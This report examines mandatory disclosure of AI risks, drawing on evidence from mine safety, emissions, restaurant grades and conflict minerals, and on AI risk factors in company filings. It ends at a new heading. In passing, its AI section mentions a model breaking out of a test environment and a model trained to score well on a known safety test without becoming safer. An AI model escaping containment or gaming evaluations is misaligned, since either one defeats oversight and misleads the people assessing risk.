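# Mandatory disclosure of AI risks as an alternative to conduct rules and corporate-purpose reform

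## Three ways to restrain an AI company, and how disclosure is meant to work

A disclosure mandate is a legal duty to publish or report information. It leaves the underlying conduct to the company, so a factory that must report its toxic emissions may keep emitting unless another rule forbids it. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) traces such mandates in the United States to the Food and Drug Act of 1906, which required accurate food labels, and to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which required companies that sell shares to the public to reveal their earnings and liabilities. Legislators have since extended them to nutrition, pollution and car safety, and in the 2020s to artificial intelligence (AI). The reasoning is much the same each time. People inside a company know things about its products that outsiders do not, and they often have reason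 to keep quiet.

Governments have two other ways to restrain an AI company. One is a conduct rule, a legal duty to do or refrain from something, such as testing a model before release. The European Union's AI Act contains one for the data behind "high-risk" systems, such as those used in health care or criminal justice. As Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, the data must be "sufficiently representative" and as free of errors as possible. Once the rule applies, a developer with unrepresentative data will break it even if it discloses the problem.

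Purpose reform changes a company's legal form or its directors' duties so that the people who run it must weigh interests besides shareholders' returns. This departs from what *Stakeholderism Silo Busting* (Kovvali, 2022) calls the orthodox view, that corporate law should serve only shareholders' financial interests. Anthropic, for example, is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public benefit.

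California's SB 53 is a disclosure mandate for AI that requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. Such a law is a middle route because it neither dictates conduct, such as whether to release a model, nor changes directors' duties. Fung and colleagues write that a pollution limit or tax gives a company an unambiguous signal about what the government wants, while a disclosure mandate does not specify whether, when or how the company should change and relies on other people's reactions for pressure. Weil, Graham and Fung, in *Targeting Transparency*, observe that governments increasingly turn to disclosure when rules, taxes or subsidies prove impractical.

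Under US securities law, for example, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that oversees the sale of shares, reviews a company's offering documents for sufficient disclosure. It does not decide whether the business is worthy, as the legal scholar Hillary Sale (2019) stresses in *Disclosure's Purpose*, and a company may sell a risky product that it has described in full. Whether disclosure restrains the company then depends on how people respond to it.

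### Four channels from information to conduct

Fung and colleagues break disclosure into a cycle of six parts: (1) a mandate produces (2) new information; a reader (3) notices and interprets it, then (4) acts differently; the company (5) notices and interprets the reader's action, then (6) changes what it does. The cycle can stop at any point. The information has to be true, and specific and comparable enough for the reader to tell a careful company from a careless one. The reader has to understand it, care about it and have some leverage over the company. Even then, managers may misread the reader's response. For example, a cereal maker whose sugary brands lose sales may blame a rival's advertising.

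**Investors.** If an AI company reports a dangerous flaw in one of its models, investors expect lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, and lower their estimate of its profits. The share price falls. The company's cost of capital rises because it raises less money for each new share it sells, and managers who own shares lose money. Shareholders can vote against the directors, and sue if the report was false. In *Mixed Company*, the corporate-law scholar Ann Lipton (2018) lists efficient pricing, cheaper capital for the better companies and closer monitoring of managers among the recognized benefits of securities disclosure.

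Each step works only under certain conditions. The danger must threaten the company's profits, not just other people. The company must have sold securities to the public, since a company that stays private doesn't owe the public these reports. Shareholders must have votes, which Snap, the maker of Snapchat, did not give to buyers in its initial public offering. Lipton notes that investors who sue can recover damages only for monetary losses that the lie caused. Someone who bought shares because of a false safety claim but lost no money on them has no remedy.

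**The public.** Customers can buy elsewhere, employees can leave, journalists can turn a dull filing into a story, and voters can press for a law. Fung and colleagues find that information matters to people when it is valuable to them, easy to understand, and available when and where they were already going to make a decision. Hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows meet these conditions because diners see a single letter at the door and can usually go to another restaurant nearby. Labels on hazardous substances in workplaces had little effect, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to improve the jobs they had.

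AI looks more like the workplace. Shen and colleagues point out that developers of generative models mostly train them on as much of the internet as they can get, so a customer who objects to the practice may find no product without it. Safety is also difficult because the person who pays for a model may not be the person it hurts. A customer can be content with a system that helps a stranger break into a hospital's computers. The public channel probably depends on reporters, academics and campaigners who read the technical documents and complain publicly.

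**Officials.** Regulators cannot prohibit a practice they do not know about, as Lipton (2022) remarks in *Corporate Reporting*. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, gives disclosure to officials a large role. It recommends that they collect reports of harm after a model's release. An agency may find that it already has the power to act on a report, or the report may show that no agency has that power. The readers are professionals, and the reports can be useful without being public.

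This channel needs an official with the expertise to understand the report and the authority to act on it, and neither is assured. California's AB 2013, which requires developers to post summaries of their training data, assigns enforcement to no particular agency, and Shen and colleagues find that government agencies have few if any AI experts. Official action also complicates the idea of disclosure as a middle route. If officials respond to a disclosure by ordering a company to stop, the disclosure has served as the first stage of a conduct rule, and companies that prefer disclosure to regulation may have misjudged what they were accepting.

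Mandatory disclosure is meant to change the company itself. Before a company can describe its risk controls, someone has to find out what they are. Directors question managers, managers question engineers, and the answers go into a document for which people can be held to account. A company with nothing to report under a required heading stands out beside its competitors, so it builds the missing system in order to have something to report. Sale calls this theory "information-forcing-substance". This can happen without any outsider reading the document, but someone inside the company must expect that an outsider might.

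A contributor to a 2015 debate in The Regulatory Review, an online publication on regulation, argues that once carmakers had to disclose how easily their vehicles roll over, they could no longer plead ignorance and began to measure and reduce the risk. Disclosure works best in this way when the mandate is specific enough to make an empty answer embarrassing, and when whoever discovers the problem can get it fixed. Liability can discourage full disclosure. Shen and colleagues observe that a developer who discloses fully under AB 2013 gives evidence to people who might sue over copyright, and may rationally prefer the smaller penalty for saying too little.

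### Material to investors, material to everyone else

Securities disclosure, the most developed of these systems, depends on whether a fact is "material". In US securities law, that means important to a reasonable investor's decision, not to society. A grave danger to the public may barely affect the share price, while a delayed product launch may affect it a lot and do the public little harm.

The SEC's governing statutes leave some room for a wider view. *Human Capital Management Disclosures* (2025) notes that they grant the agency broad authority to compel disclosures "necessary or appropriate" for the protection of investors or in the public interest. But Lipton wrote in 2018 that the agency had resisted demands for more disclosure about sustainability and political spending. People who want social information therefore present it as financial information. Her example is a trust that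 pays for the health care of retired auto workers and asked drug companies to explain their prices to shareholders, arguing that high prices might provoke a backlash and hurt the companies. Lipton thinks it far more plausible that the trust wanted cheaper drugs.

To see why the distinction matters for AI, suppose a company's model has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected cost to society is 0.01 × $50 billion, or $500 million a year. Suppose also that the company would pay only $5 billion, because many victims could not prove which model had harmed them, or because no law holds a developer liable for what someone else does with its product. The expected cost to its investors is then 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year.

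Now consider a precaution that would remove the danger altogether and cost $200 million a year. Society would gain a net $300 million a year, while the investors would lose a net $150 million. If the investors care only about money, they will favor spending at most $50 million a year on precautions. Even a complete, honest and clear disclosure would not change this, because their preference does not result from a mistake.

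The company's share price would not fall much either. At a discount rate of 5%, an expected loss of $50 million a year is equivalent to losing about $1 billion today, or 0.2% of the value of a $500 billion company. Its lawyers could plausibly argue that the danger is not material.

The $5 billion can change. It should include lost customers and the cost of any new regulation as well as damages, so public anger or a stricter liability law would raise it. The public and officials can therefore act on a disclosure partly by making investors care about it.

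One reply from finance is that large index funds and pension funds own a slice of nearly every listed company, so when one holding damages another, the same investor pays. If $20 billion of the $50 billion falls on other listed companies, and the company's $5 billion goes to victims outside the stock market, investors who own the whole market stand to lose $25 billion between them.

| Who bears the loss | Loss if the harm occurs | Expected loss per year, and the most worth paying to prevent it |
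|---|---|---|
| Investors in the AI company alone | $5 billion | $50 million |
| Investors who own the whole market | $25 billion | $250 million |
| Society | $50 billion | $500 million |

On these figures, the whole-market investors should support the $200 million precaution that the company's other shareholders would reject. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but half of the harm is still missing from these investors' financial losses, which include a death only as lost sales or lost output. They also own the companies that sell chips to AI developers and those that hope to profit from the models, so they have a financial interest in fast development as well as in caution.

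Funds may also lack leverage, because founders and early backers, whose fortunes lie in one company, may hold the controlling votes. A fund that pays for a campaign also shares the benefit with every rival fund. The law complicates matters further. Lipton explains that corporate managers are usually seen as obligated to maximize their own shareholders' wealth, and the federal statute on private pensions is often read to require fund managers to seek only financial gain for the fund. A whole-market argument can satisfy that reading because it concerns the fund's own wealth, but the manager would have to defend an estimate like "1% a year" for an event that has never happened.

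### The dispute over mandated disclosure

A broader criticism is that disclosure mandates fail no matter who is meant to read the disclosures. Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010), in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, located several hundred disclosure statutes in three American states and surveyed the research on whether such laws work. They concluded that failure is inherent in the technique. It works only if lawmakers choose the right facts, companies assemble and present them properly, and readers notice, understand, remember and use them, and all of this is unlikely to happen. More information may not help even diligent readers. In one experiment they cite, expert horse-race handicappers grew more confident as they received more facts about each race, but predicted no better with 40 than with 5.

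Disclosures also compete for readers' attention. *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015), a short summary of the same two scholars' case, describes a mortgage form that a federal agency carefully redesigned and successfully tested. Borrowers then received it at signing in a stack of at least 50 forms.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider also object to disclosure mandates on political grounds. Corporations prefer them to stronger regulation, and legislatures sometimes pass them unanimously. Lawmakers who have passed one, they argue, regard the job as done and avoid the harder work of devising something better. Disclosure can even protect the company. A court may strike out an oppressive contract term because the seller hid it, but this is harder once the seller has handed over the required form. Another contributor to The Regulatory Review's debate, who does not share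 their skepticism about regulation, agrees that disclosure can be a "fig leaf".

The argument about readers applies only partly to AI. Ben-Shahar and Schneider have in mind an ordinary person facing an unfamiliar choice, such as a patient or a borrower, and they concede that simple information like a restaurant grade can work. The readers of an AI developer's safety report are mostly specialists. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that specialists need a mandate, since consumer watchdogs can test a product for themselves. Watchdogs can do this with a toaster, but an outsider who tests a finished AI model cannot learn whether the developer ignored a warning from its own staff, and often cannot establish what data went into the model. The political charge applies to AI in full, because it does not depend on who the reader is. The best answer to it, which the defender of rollover ratings makes in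 The Regulatory Review, is that every regulation crowds out some other one, so the critic has to show that a better rule was actually available.

Shen and colleagues apply the criticism directly to AI, though they discuss training data rather than safety. They name three fallacies, each a gap. One is the specification gap, between a law's purpose and what it makes companies disclose. Someone who wants to know whether a model learned from her personal data would need to query the dataset, but no current policy lets her do that. She gets only a general statement that personal data may be present.

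The enforcement gap is the difference between what a disclosure law requires and what anyone can check or punish. Violations of AB 2013 would probably fall under a California statute with civil penalties of up to $2,500 each, while EU fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover. Checking is harder still, because no one can tell from a trained model whether a summary of its training data was accurate.

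The impact gap lies between disclosure and any change in behavior. A company can comply with a phrase like "publicly available online content", which is useless because nearly every company could say the same. Companies can also warn too much. After US law required labels to declare sesame, food companies reported the ingredient more often, since over-reporting carried less risk of a penalty. Similarly, a company can protect itself with boilerplate that lists every conceivable danger without distinguishing among them. The paper recommends keeping disclosure but giving each mandate a clear objective, a standard format, an agency with money to enforce it, and help for the intermediaries who can analyze the results.

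Lipton starts from a different failing, which is that disclosure is aimed at investors. Her longer article, *Not Everything Is About Investors*, recounts that reformers in the Progressive Era and again in the 1970s proposed that corporations make general disclosures to the public. Both times the effort ended up serving investors, who were expected to stand in for society. She thinks this arrangement no longer works, because companies can now grow enormous without selling shares to the public, and so without reporting. When companies do report, investors get the information they need to push managers toward profit, while employees and customers get little they can use to push back.

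As a remedy, *Corporate Reporting* proposes requiring all large companies, listed or private, to report on matters such as working conditions, environmental impact, political activity and the safety of their products. Size would be measured by assets, employees and revenues, and readers would not have to justify their interest in the information as financial. Including private companies matters for AI because OpenAI and Anthropic both became very large before either had public shareholders, and a mandate limited to listed companies would have missed those years.

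The proposal removes the need to find a financial excuse for a social question, and it would require a company to discuss the missing $45 billion in the example. It does less to give people leverage over the company. An employee or a neighbor who reads the report has no vote at the shareholders' meeting and, unless the statute creates one, no right to sue over a false statement. The long list of topics also risks the overload that Ben-Shahar and Schneider describe. A narrower mandate, confined to severe risks and addressed to officials who can act on them, would avoid some of that but depend heavily on those officials.

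## What disclosure mandates did in other industries

Ben-Shahar and Schneider's claim that mandated disclosure fails is partly empirical, and economists have tested it in several industries. A mandate usually covers a whole industry at once, and often nobody measured the harm beforehand, so it is hard to know what would have happened without the mandate. The better studies compare changes at companies covered by the mandate with changes at similar companies that were not. If injuries fall 20% at the covered companies and 8% at the others, researchers attribute the 12-point difference to the mandate. This method works only if both groups would have followed the same trend without the mandate, which researchers check by looking at earlier years.

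### Mine safety

In April 2010, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Congress responded with a section of the Dodd-Frank Act, which was mainly a financial reform law. The section requires mine owners that file reports with the SEC to list severe safety citations, proposed fines, legal actions and deaths in their quarterly and annual reports. They must also file a notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger. The duty has no materiality threshold, so a company must list a citation even if investors would not care about it.

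The Mine Safety and Health Administration, the federal agency that inspects mines, had already been posting this information online since 2000, usually within a day. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2016), in *The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports*, used this fact to isolate the effect of telling investors. Most mandates make companies start measuring something and publishing it at the same time, so researchers cannot tell which of the two mattered. Here the agency had inspected mines and published the results for a decade, and the law only required companies to repeat them in documents that investors read. Repeating them could still matter because the agency's website often listed a mine under the name of a subsidiary, so outsiders had to work out which corporation owned it.

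The study covers 2002 to 2013 and compares about 2,700 mines whose owners had to disclose with about 23,500 whose owners did not. After the law took effect, citations per hour of inspection fell 11% at the disclosing mines relative to the others, and injuries per hour worked fell 13%. The injury figure is stronger evidence, because managers might have talked inspectors out of writing citations. It includes only injuries that killed or permanently disabled someone or kept a worker off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide.

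Public anger over the disaster might have affected listed companies more than private ones, although the two groups had followed similar trends before 2010 and responded alike to a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine.

The improvement came with a 7.1% drop in coal output per hour worked at the disclosing mines relative to the others. If labor accounts for about 12.5% of a coal mine's revenue, as the researchers assume, the lost productivity cost owners about 0.9% of revenue (7.1% × 12.5%).

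Investors reacted to the filings. A company's shares fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after it reported an imminent danger, and by 2.02% if the report was its first. Before the law, when such orders appeared only on the agency's website, Christensen and colleagues found no detectable fall. Mutual funds also cut their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed a notice as when the order appeared only online, according to *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?*, a summary from Chicago Booth, where three of the researchers worked. The share-price evidence is thin, with 206 filings and several results of borderline statistical significance. Senior executives also had to sign off on the safety record every quarter, so some of the law's effect may have come from their attention rather than from investors.

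This is the best evidence that disclosure to investors can make a dangerous business safer, but it shows disclosure making existing conduct rules more effective, not replacing them. A government inspector wrote every citation, and each one recorded a breach of a federal safety rule.

### Toxic emissions

Since 1987, the Toxics Release Inventory has required US manufacturers with at least ten full-time employees to report how much they release of each listed substance that they make or use in quantity. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) collects and publishes the figures. Reported releases fell by more than 45% between 1988 and 1994.

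Investors seemed to be part of the reason companies cut their emissions after the Toxics Release Inventory made them public. Hamilton (1995), in *Pollution as News*, found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock value on the day the first figures came out. Konar and Cohen (1997), in *Information As Regulation*, found that the companies whose shares fell most that day later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

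Bui (2005), in *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, casts doubt on this account. The earlier studies treated each company as independent evidence, but every company's figures came out on the same day, so any other news that hurt polluting industries that day would have moved all their shares together. When Bui corrected for this among petroleum companies, she found no significant fall in share prices.

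Bui also found that refineries' toxic releases fell as they spent more on controlling ordinary air pollutants, which conduct rules already limited, so much of the improvement was a by-product of those rules. Refineries were also cleaner in states that had set their own targets for reducing toxic releases. Bui concludes that the inventory probably worked mainly by giving state and local governments figures on which to base stricter regulation. Her evidence comes from one industry, and investors may have mattered more in others. Still, the 45% fall cannot be attributed to disclosure, because there was no comparison group and no record from before 1987.

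Releases may not have fallen by as much as companies reported. The public cannot verify the figures, and the EPA's quality surveys covered only about 50 plants. Air monitors have not always detected the large drops that companies reported. Reporting may become more accurate with time, as Zahren, Iverson and colleagues (2014) found for lead in *Evidence That the Accuracy of Self-Reported Lead Emissions Data Improved*. Errors can also make a company look worse than it is. A ProPublica reporter investigated an apparent hot spot of cancer-causing air in Portland and found that the alarming data were wrong.

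### Greenhouse gases

Since late 2013 the UK has required listed companies incorporated there to state their total greenhouse-gas emissions, in tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, in their annual reports. As with the mines, much of the information was already public. European power plants, steel mills and other large sites already had to report verified emissions to a public register, though readers had to add up the figures for a company's sites to get its total.

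Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance*, compared sites owned by UK-listed companies with sites owned by listed companies elsewhere in Europe, over ten years around the introduction of the UK's carbon disclosure mandate. The companies under the mandate cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. Jouvenot and Krueger (2019), in *Mandatory Corporate Carbon Disclosure*, put the cut at about 16%, but they relied on figures that companies had volunteered and on outside estimates, so the lower number deserves more weight. Even the lower number is uncertain, because the same regulations introduced other environmental reporting duties, and Downar and colleagues cannot rule out that companies moved some emissions to plants outside Europe.

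The US mandate produced information that mostly had not existed before. From 2010 the EPA required more than 6,200 industrial facilities, which together emitted about half of the country's greenhouse gases, to measure and report their emissions. It first published the figures in January 2012. Tomar (2023), in *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking*, compared these facilities with Canadian ones, which had disclosed their emissions since 2004. After publication, the US facilities' emissions fell 7.9% relative to those of the Canadian facilities. There was no significant fall while the US facilities reported only to the EPA, although this result depends on estimates of their emissions before 2010.

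These companies had to work out their own figures two years before the public could see them, and doing so seems to have changed little. Reporting the figures to an official in confidence did not change much either. This is some evidence against the theory that a mandate works by forcing a company to learn about itself.

Tomar found no strong sign that investors, customers or the general public pressed companies to cut emissions. Managers seem instead to have studied their competitors' figures. A facility that emitted more than its peers for the same output tended to make a larger cut afterwards, and differences in emissions within industries narrowed by 20–31%. The reports often gave figures for individual boilers and furnaces, so an engineer could see where a rival did better. The cuts were also larger where a state's senators favored action on climate change, which suggests that managers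 worried about future legislation. The four channels described earlier do not include competitors as readers.

Facilities certify their own reports, which the EPA checks electronically. A false or missing report can cost up to $37,500 a day, but when Tomar wrote, the EPA had never taken enforcement action under the program, so facilities had cut emissions without any being punished.

The program may not last. In September 2025 the EPA proposed to end reporting for nearly all categories of facility. According to the National Law Review's *States Continue to Expand GHG Reporting as EPA Delays Federal Requirements Again* (2026), the agency has not finalized the proposal but has twice postponed the deadline for reporting 2025 emissions, most recently to March 2027. Two environmental groups sued in October 2026 over the latest delay.

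### Restaurant hygiene grades

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of filthy restaurant kitchens. Two months later Los Angeles County introduced letter-grade cards, based on inspections it had long carried out. Most cities in the county soon required restaurants to display them.

Jin and Leslie (2003) reported in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* that the grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. They also found that restaurants with an A took in about 5% more revenue than those with a B, whereas scores had not affected revenue before the cards. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell 20% compared with the rest of California. The Transparency Policy Project, which studies disclosure mandates, reports that the share of restaurants with an A rose from 58% at the start to 83% by 2003. The case became a standard example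 of successful disclosure, and many other cities adopted grades.

Sixteen years later, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital records from five years to 26. The longer record showed that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history had struck Southern California before the grade cards appeared, and that illness in Los Angeles had been falling since a peak in 1994. The researchers found the same "effect" when they applied the original method to neighboring counties that had not changed their grading, and it disappeared when they used better comparisons.

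In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell relative to central and northern California. They conceded that the fall was insignificant relative to the rest of Southern California, and suggested that the Los Angeles cards might have improved hygiene in nearby counties too. That is possible, since some restaurant chains operate in several counties, but the outbreak is a simpler explanation for the same pattern.

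Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that diners and restaurants responded to the cards still stands. But a published measure can improve while the harm it stands for stays the same, and inspectors may have become more generous once a low score could cost a restaurant money. Jin and Leslie had used the fall in illness to argue that kitchens really were cleaner. Without that evidence, some of the rise in scores could be due to leniency.

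### Conflict minerals

Another section of Dodd-Frank has had much poorer results than the one on mine safety. It covers tin, tantalum, tungsten and gold, whose sale had helped finance armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of the Congo. Companies that file reports with the SEC and need these minerals for their products must ask where they came from. If the minerals may have come from Congo or an adjoining country, the companies must investigate their suppliers and publish a report. Supporters hoped manufacturers would then push their suppliers to avoid mines that armed groups controlled.

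The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed a sample of the first filings, from 2014. It estimated that 67% of the companies could not determine whether their minerals came from the region, and it found none that could say whether the minerals had benefited armed groups. In 2024 the office reported no evidence that the rule had reduced violence in eastern Congo. It also linked the rule to the spread of violence around small gold mines, perhaps because gold is easier to smuggle than the other minerals.

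Electronics companies may be many transactions away from a mine, and smelters mix ore from different places, so the companies reported mostly on the questions they had asked their suppliers. Because no inspector had recorded which mines were paying armed groups, readers could not tell a careful company from one that had only sent out a questionnaire. A federal appeals court also struck down part of the required disclosure on free-speech grounds.

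The comparison with mine safety is useful because both disclosure duties came from the same statute and used the same agency's filings. A mine owner controlled the danger and could repeat information from a government record of its own conduct, while an electronics company usually had neither that control nor such a record.

### Conditions under which disclosure changed conduct

The mandates with the best evidence behind them largely share five conditions:

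1. The harm is countable. Serious injuries and tonnes of gas are. One phone's contribution to a war is not.
2. Companies use a common unit. Downar and colleagues point out that claims about other kinds of corporate responsibility, such as fair labor practices, are hard to assess because nobody agrees on how to measure them.
3. The events are frequent enough for a reader to see a change within a few years.
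4. Someone outside the company makes or verifies the record. The US greenhouse-gas program is a partial exception, since companies certify their own figures.
5. A reader can act on the information, whether by selling shares, passing a stricter state law or copying a competitor's cleaner process.

The list comes from a handful of cases, and researchers' methods have probably shaped it. Economists cannot estimate a mandate's effect on a harm that nobody measures, so a mandate could have reduced such a harm without leaving any evidence.

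The mine study also shows how a mandate can address events that are too rare to track. A typical mine has no serious injuries in a given year, so an investor could learn little about it from injuries alone. The law therefore relies mainly on citations, which are far more common and come before most injuries. Disasters are even rarer than injuries, and Christensen and colleagues cite a count of five in US mines between 2000 and 2014, which is too few to show whether the law has prevented any.

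### Applying the conditions to frontier AI

A frontier AI developer might disclose its view of catastrophic risks, such as the risk that a model helps someone make a biological weapon. It might report incidents, such as a model breaking out of a test environment. Or it might publish the results of a fixed test, such as how often a model agrees to help with a cyberattack. These kinds of disclosure differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions.

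| Condition | Catastrophic risk | Incidents | Results of a set test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countable harm | No, only estimates | Yes, once there is a definition | Yes, though as a sign of harm |
| Common unit | None agreed | Possible, if reports include severity and amount of use | Yes, if every developer runs the same test |
| Frequent events | No | Probably | As often as someone runs the test |
| Independent record | No | Only when an outsider notices | Possible, if outsiders can test the model |
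| Reader able to act | Mainly officials | Officials, customers, competitors | Officials, customers, competitors |

A mandate confined to catastrophic risk would resemble the conflict-minerals rule more than the mine-safety rule. Developers would describe their inquiries and precautions, and readers would have trouble judging whether these were adequate. An official with the expertise to question the descriptions could still find them useful, but none of the successful cases relied on such an official.

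Incidents are more promising, but a count alone could mislead. Suppose one developer reports 12 incidents in a year and another reports 3. If the first company's models carried out 600 million tasks and the second's 50 million, the first had 2 incidents per 100 million tasks and the second had 6, three times the first's rate. The second company may also have looked less hard for incidents. The mine researchers could divide injuries by hours worked and citations by hours of inspection. An AI mandate would need similar figures for how much people used a model and how closely the developer monitored it, or it would penalize the companies that monitor most carefully.

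Test results avoid some of these difficulties but could have the same problem as the restaurant grades. A developer can train a model to do well on a known test without making it safer in ordinary use. Incident reports would provide a check, because if scores improved year after year while the rate of serious incidents stayed the same, the test would probably be measuring the wrong thing.

Neither kind of disclosure would necessarily reveal much about the risk of a catastrophe. A citation for poor ventilation in a coal mine concerns the same gas that can explode and kill everyone underground. Nobody knows whether everyday AI failures are related to the worst ones in this way. An incident in which a model deletes a customer's files may be no evidence of whether another model could help start an epidemic. A test of the dangerous ability itself would be more like the mine citation, but publishing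 the details could help people misuse the model.

Competitors may be the most useful readers of AI risk disclosures. There are few frontier developers, and their engineers can understand one another's technical reports better than most investors or officials can. US factories seem to have learned from one another's disclosures, but those included figures for individual boilers. AI developers would need about the same level of detail to learn from one another, and they have commercial and security reasons to withhold it.

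In the mine and greenhouse-gas studies with the firmest evidence, disclosure reduced the harm by roughly 8–13%. A reduction of that size would be well worth having for common AI incidents, but if the danger is a single event that could kill thousands of people, even a 13% reduction would leave 87% of the risk.

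## AI risk factors in the annual reports of large companies

The SEC has a specific disclosure rule for mine safety but none for AI. Companies nevertheless now write a great deal about AI in the annual reports they file with the agency, under a general duty to describe risk factors, meaning anything that makes investing in them risky. These reports therefore show how much a general disclosure mandate can reveal about AI.

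### What Item 105 requires, and of whom

The risk factors in a company's annual report, Form 10-K, must follow Item 105 of Regulation S-K, the SEC's rules for everything in a filing outside the financial statements. Item 105, reproduced in FindLaw's *§ 17.229.105 (Item 105) Risk factors*, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make its securities speculative or risky. The company must give each risk its own subheading and explain in plain English how it affects the company or its securities. The rule discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business, and any they do list must go at the end of the section. If the discussion is longer than 15 pages, the company must include a summary of at most two pages.

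The SEC last revised the rule in 2020. According to the National Law Review, the agency expected the changes to produce risk factors more tailored to each company, and perhaps shorter ones. Companies must update any risk factor that has changed materially in their quarterly reports. Smaller listed companies may leave the section out.

AI risk factors get little outside checking. SEC staff must review a listed company's filings at least once every three years, and they can ask for clearer wording. Auditors examine the financial statements but not the risk factors. Neither group tests a company's AI models, so readers have to trust the company's account of what the models might do.

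The SEC's *Exchange Act Reporting and Registration* says a company must file reports if it lists its securities on a US exchange or registers a public offering. It must also file if it has more than $10 million in assets and a class of shares with at least 2,000 holders of record, or at least 500 who are not "accredited" (roughly, wealthy or professional) investors. A private developer such as OpenAI need not file until it meets one of these conditions. It can stay below the holder limits even with many more backers, because a fund generally counts as one holder however many people have money in it, and shares that employees receive as pay generally do not count.

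### How many companies name AI as a risk

The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures* reported that 12% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, named AI as a material risk in 2023, and 72% did in 2025. Vien (2025), in *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a ‘material risk’*, gives a figure of 58% for 2024. *Disclosure of AI Risks Surges from 12% to 83%* (2026), also from The Conference Board, a business research group, later raised the 2025 figure to 83%.

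In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues at Maastricht University searched more than 30,000 annual reports from over 7,000 companies for words such as "machine learning" and "chatbot". They read a random sample of 385 matches and found that only two had nothing to do with AI.

| Count | Filings covered | Share naming AI as a risk |
|---|---|---|
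| Conference Board, 2023 | S&P 500 | 12% |
| Conference Board, 2024 | S&P 500 | 58% |
| Conference Board, 2025 | S&P 500, filings available by August 15 | 72% |
| Conference Board, 2025 | S&P 500, data as of December | 83% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2020 | All companies, reports on 2020 | 4% |
| Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, 2024 | All companies, reports on 2024 | 43% |

The Conference Board dates filings by the year in which a company filed, while the Maastricht count uses the year that the report describes, so most of the filings behind the 72% and the 43% date from the same few months of early 2025. The gap between the two figures is partly due to company size, because many small companies in the Maastricht count did not have to list risk factors.

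The last two Conference Board figures both describe 2025. Some of the rise from 72% to 83% probably comes from companies whose financial year ends in summer or autumn and that had not filed by August, so the rise does not measure how much alarm grew over those four months. CFO Brew's *72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI risks on 10-Ks* (2025) explains that the Conference Board's definition of AI includes robotics and automation as well as language models, so a manufacturer that discloses risks from its robots is counted.

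Even so, the number of companies reporting AI risks has grown steeply by every count, and well beyond the technology sector. Between 2023 and 2025, the number of S&P 500 companies that named AI as a risk rose from 14 to 63 in finance and from 5 to 47 in health care. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that 26% of all companies mentioned AI among their risks but not in the description of their business, while only 7% mentioned it in the description but not among their risks.

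Companies copy some of their AI risk factors from competitors, and investors learn nothing about a company from a warning it copied. The National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors inherently defensive. Paul Atkins, who has chaired the SEC since 2025, has complained that companies include some disclosures simply because a competitor did.

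### What the companies write

Reputational damage was the most common AI risk in the Conference Board's 2025 count, named by 38% of companies. They worried about AI projects that fail to deliver, chatbots that embarrass them in front of customers, and mishandled personal data. Cybersecurity came next at 20%. Companies feared that AI gives attackers better tools and that their own AI systems give attackers more places to break in. Forty-one companies mentioned changing regulation, and 24 mentioned intellectual property disputes.

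The Maastricht researchers chose 50 companies for a closer reading: the ten largest listed US technology companies, 20 at random, and 20 that had just mentioned AI as a risk for the first time but did not mention it in their business section. Two researchers separately labeled 444 sentences as legal, competitive, reputational or societal risks, and agreed on 82% to 95.5% of them, depending on the category. The average filing had 11 sentences on legal risk, eight on competition, five on risks to society and two on reputation.

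Reputational risk ranks first in one study and last in the other. The Conference Board counted companies while the Maastricht team counted sentences, and a single event can fall into several risk categories, so neither ranking reliably shows what companies fear most. For example, a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice could injure a patient and lead to a lawsuit and bad publicity.

The researchers found nothing in the 50 filings about AI displacing workers, damage to the environment, or dangerous capabilities in AI models. The ten technology companies tended to attribute harm to other people's misuse of their products or to faulty data from elsewhere, and seldom to their own decisions. The researchers also found vague, boilerplate language in all three groups but did not measure how much of the text it made up.

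In *The AI Disclosure Paradox*, Karasan (2026) estimated how many of about 26,000 passages on AI in the filings of S&P 500 companies described AI that the company was actually using. A language model classified the passages, and Karasan corrected the totals using a sample of 1,000 that a person had labeled. Between 2017–2022 and 2023–2025, the number of AI passages per filing grew 6.3-fold, but the share describing actual use fell from 26% to 13%. Most of the added text was general or unclear. Companies reported about 3.3 times as many real uses of AI per filing, but readers had to get through more text to find each one. The other 87% of passages in 2023–2025 were not all padding, since a passage about a genuine risk would also count as non-use.

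### Harm to outsiders in the filings of Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta

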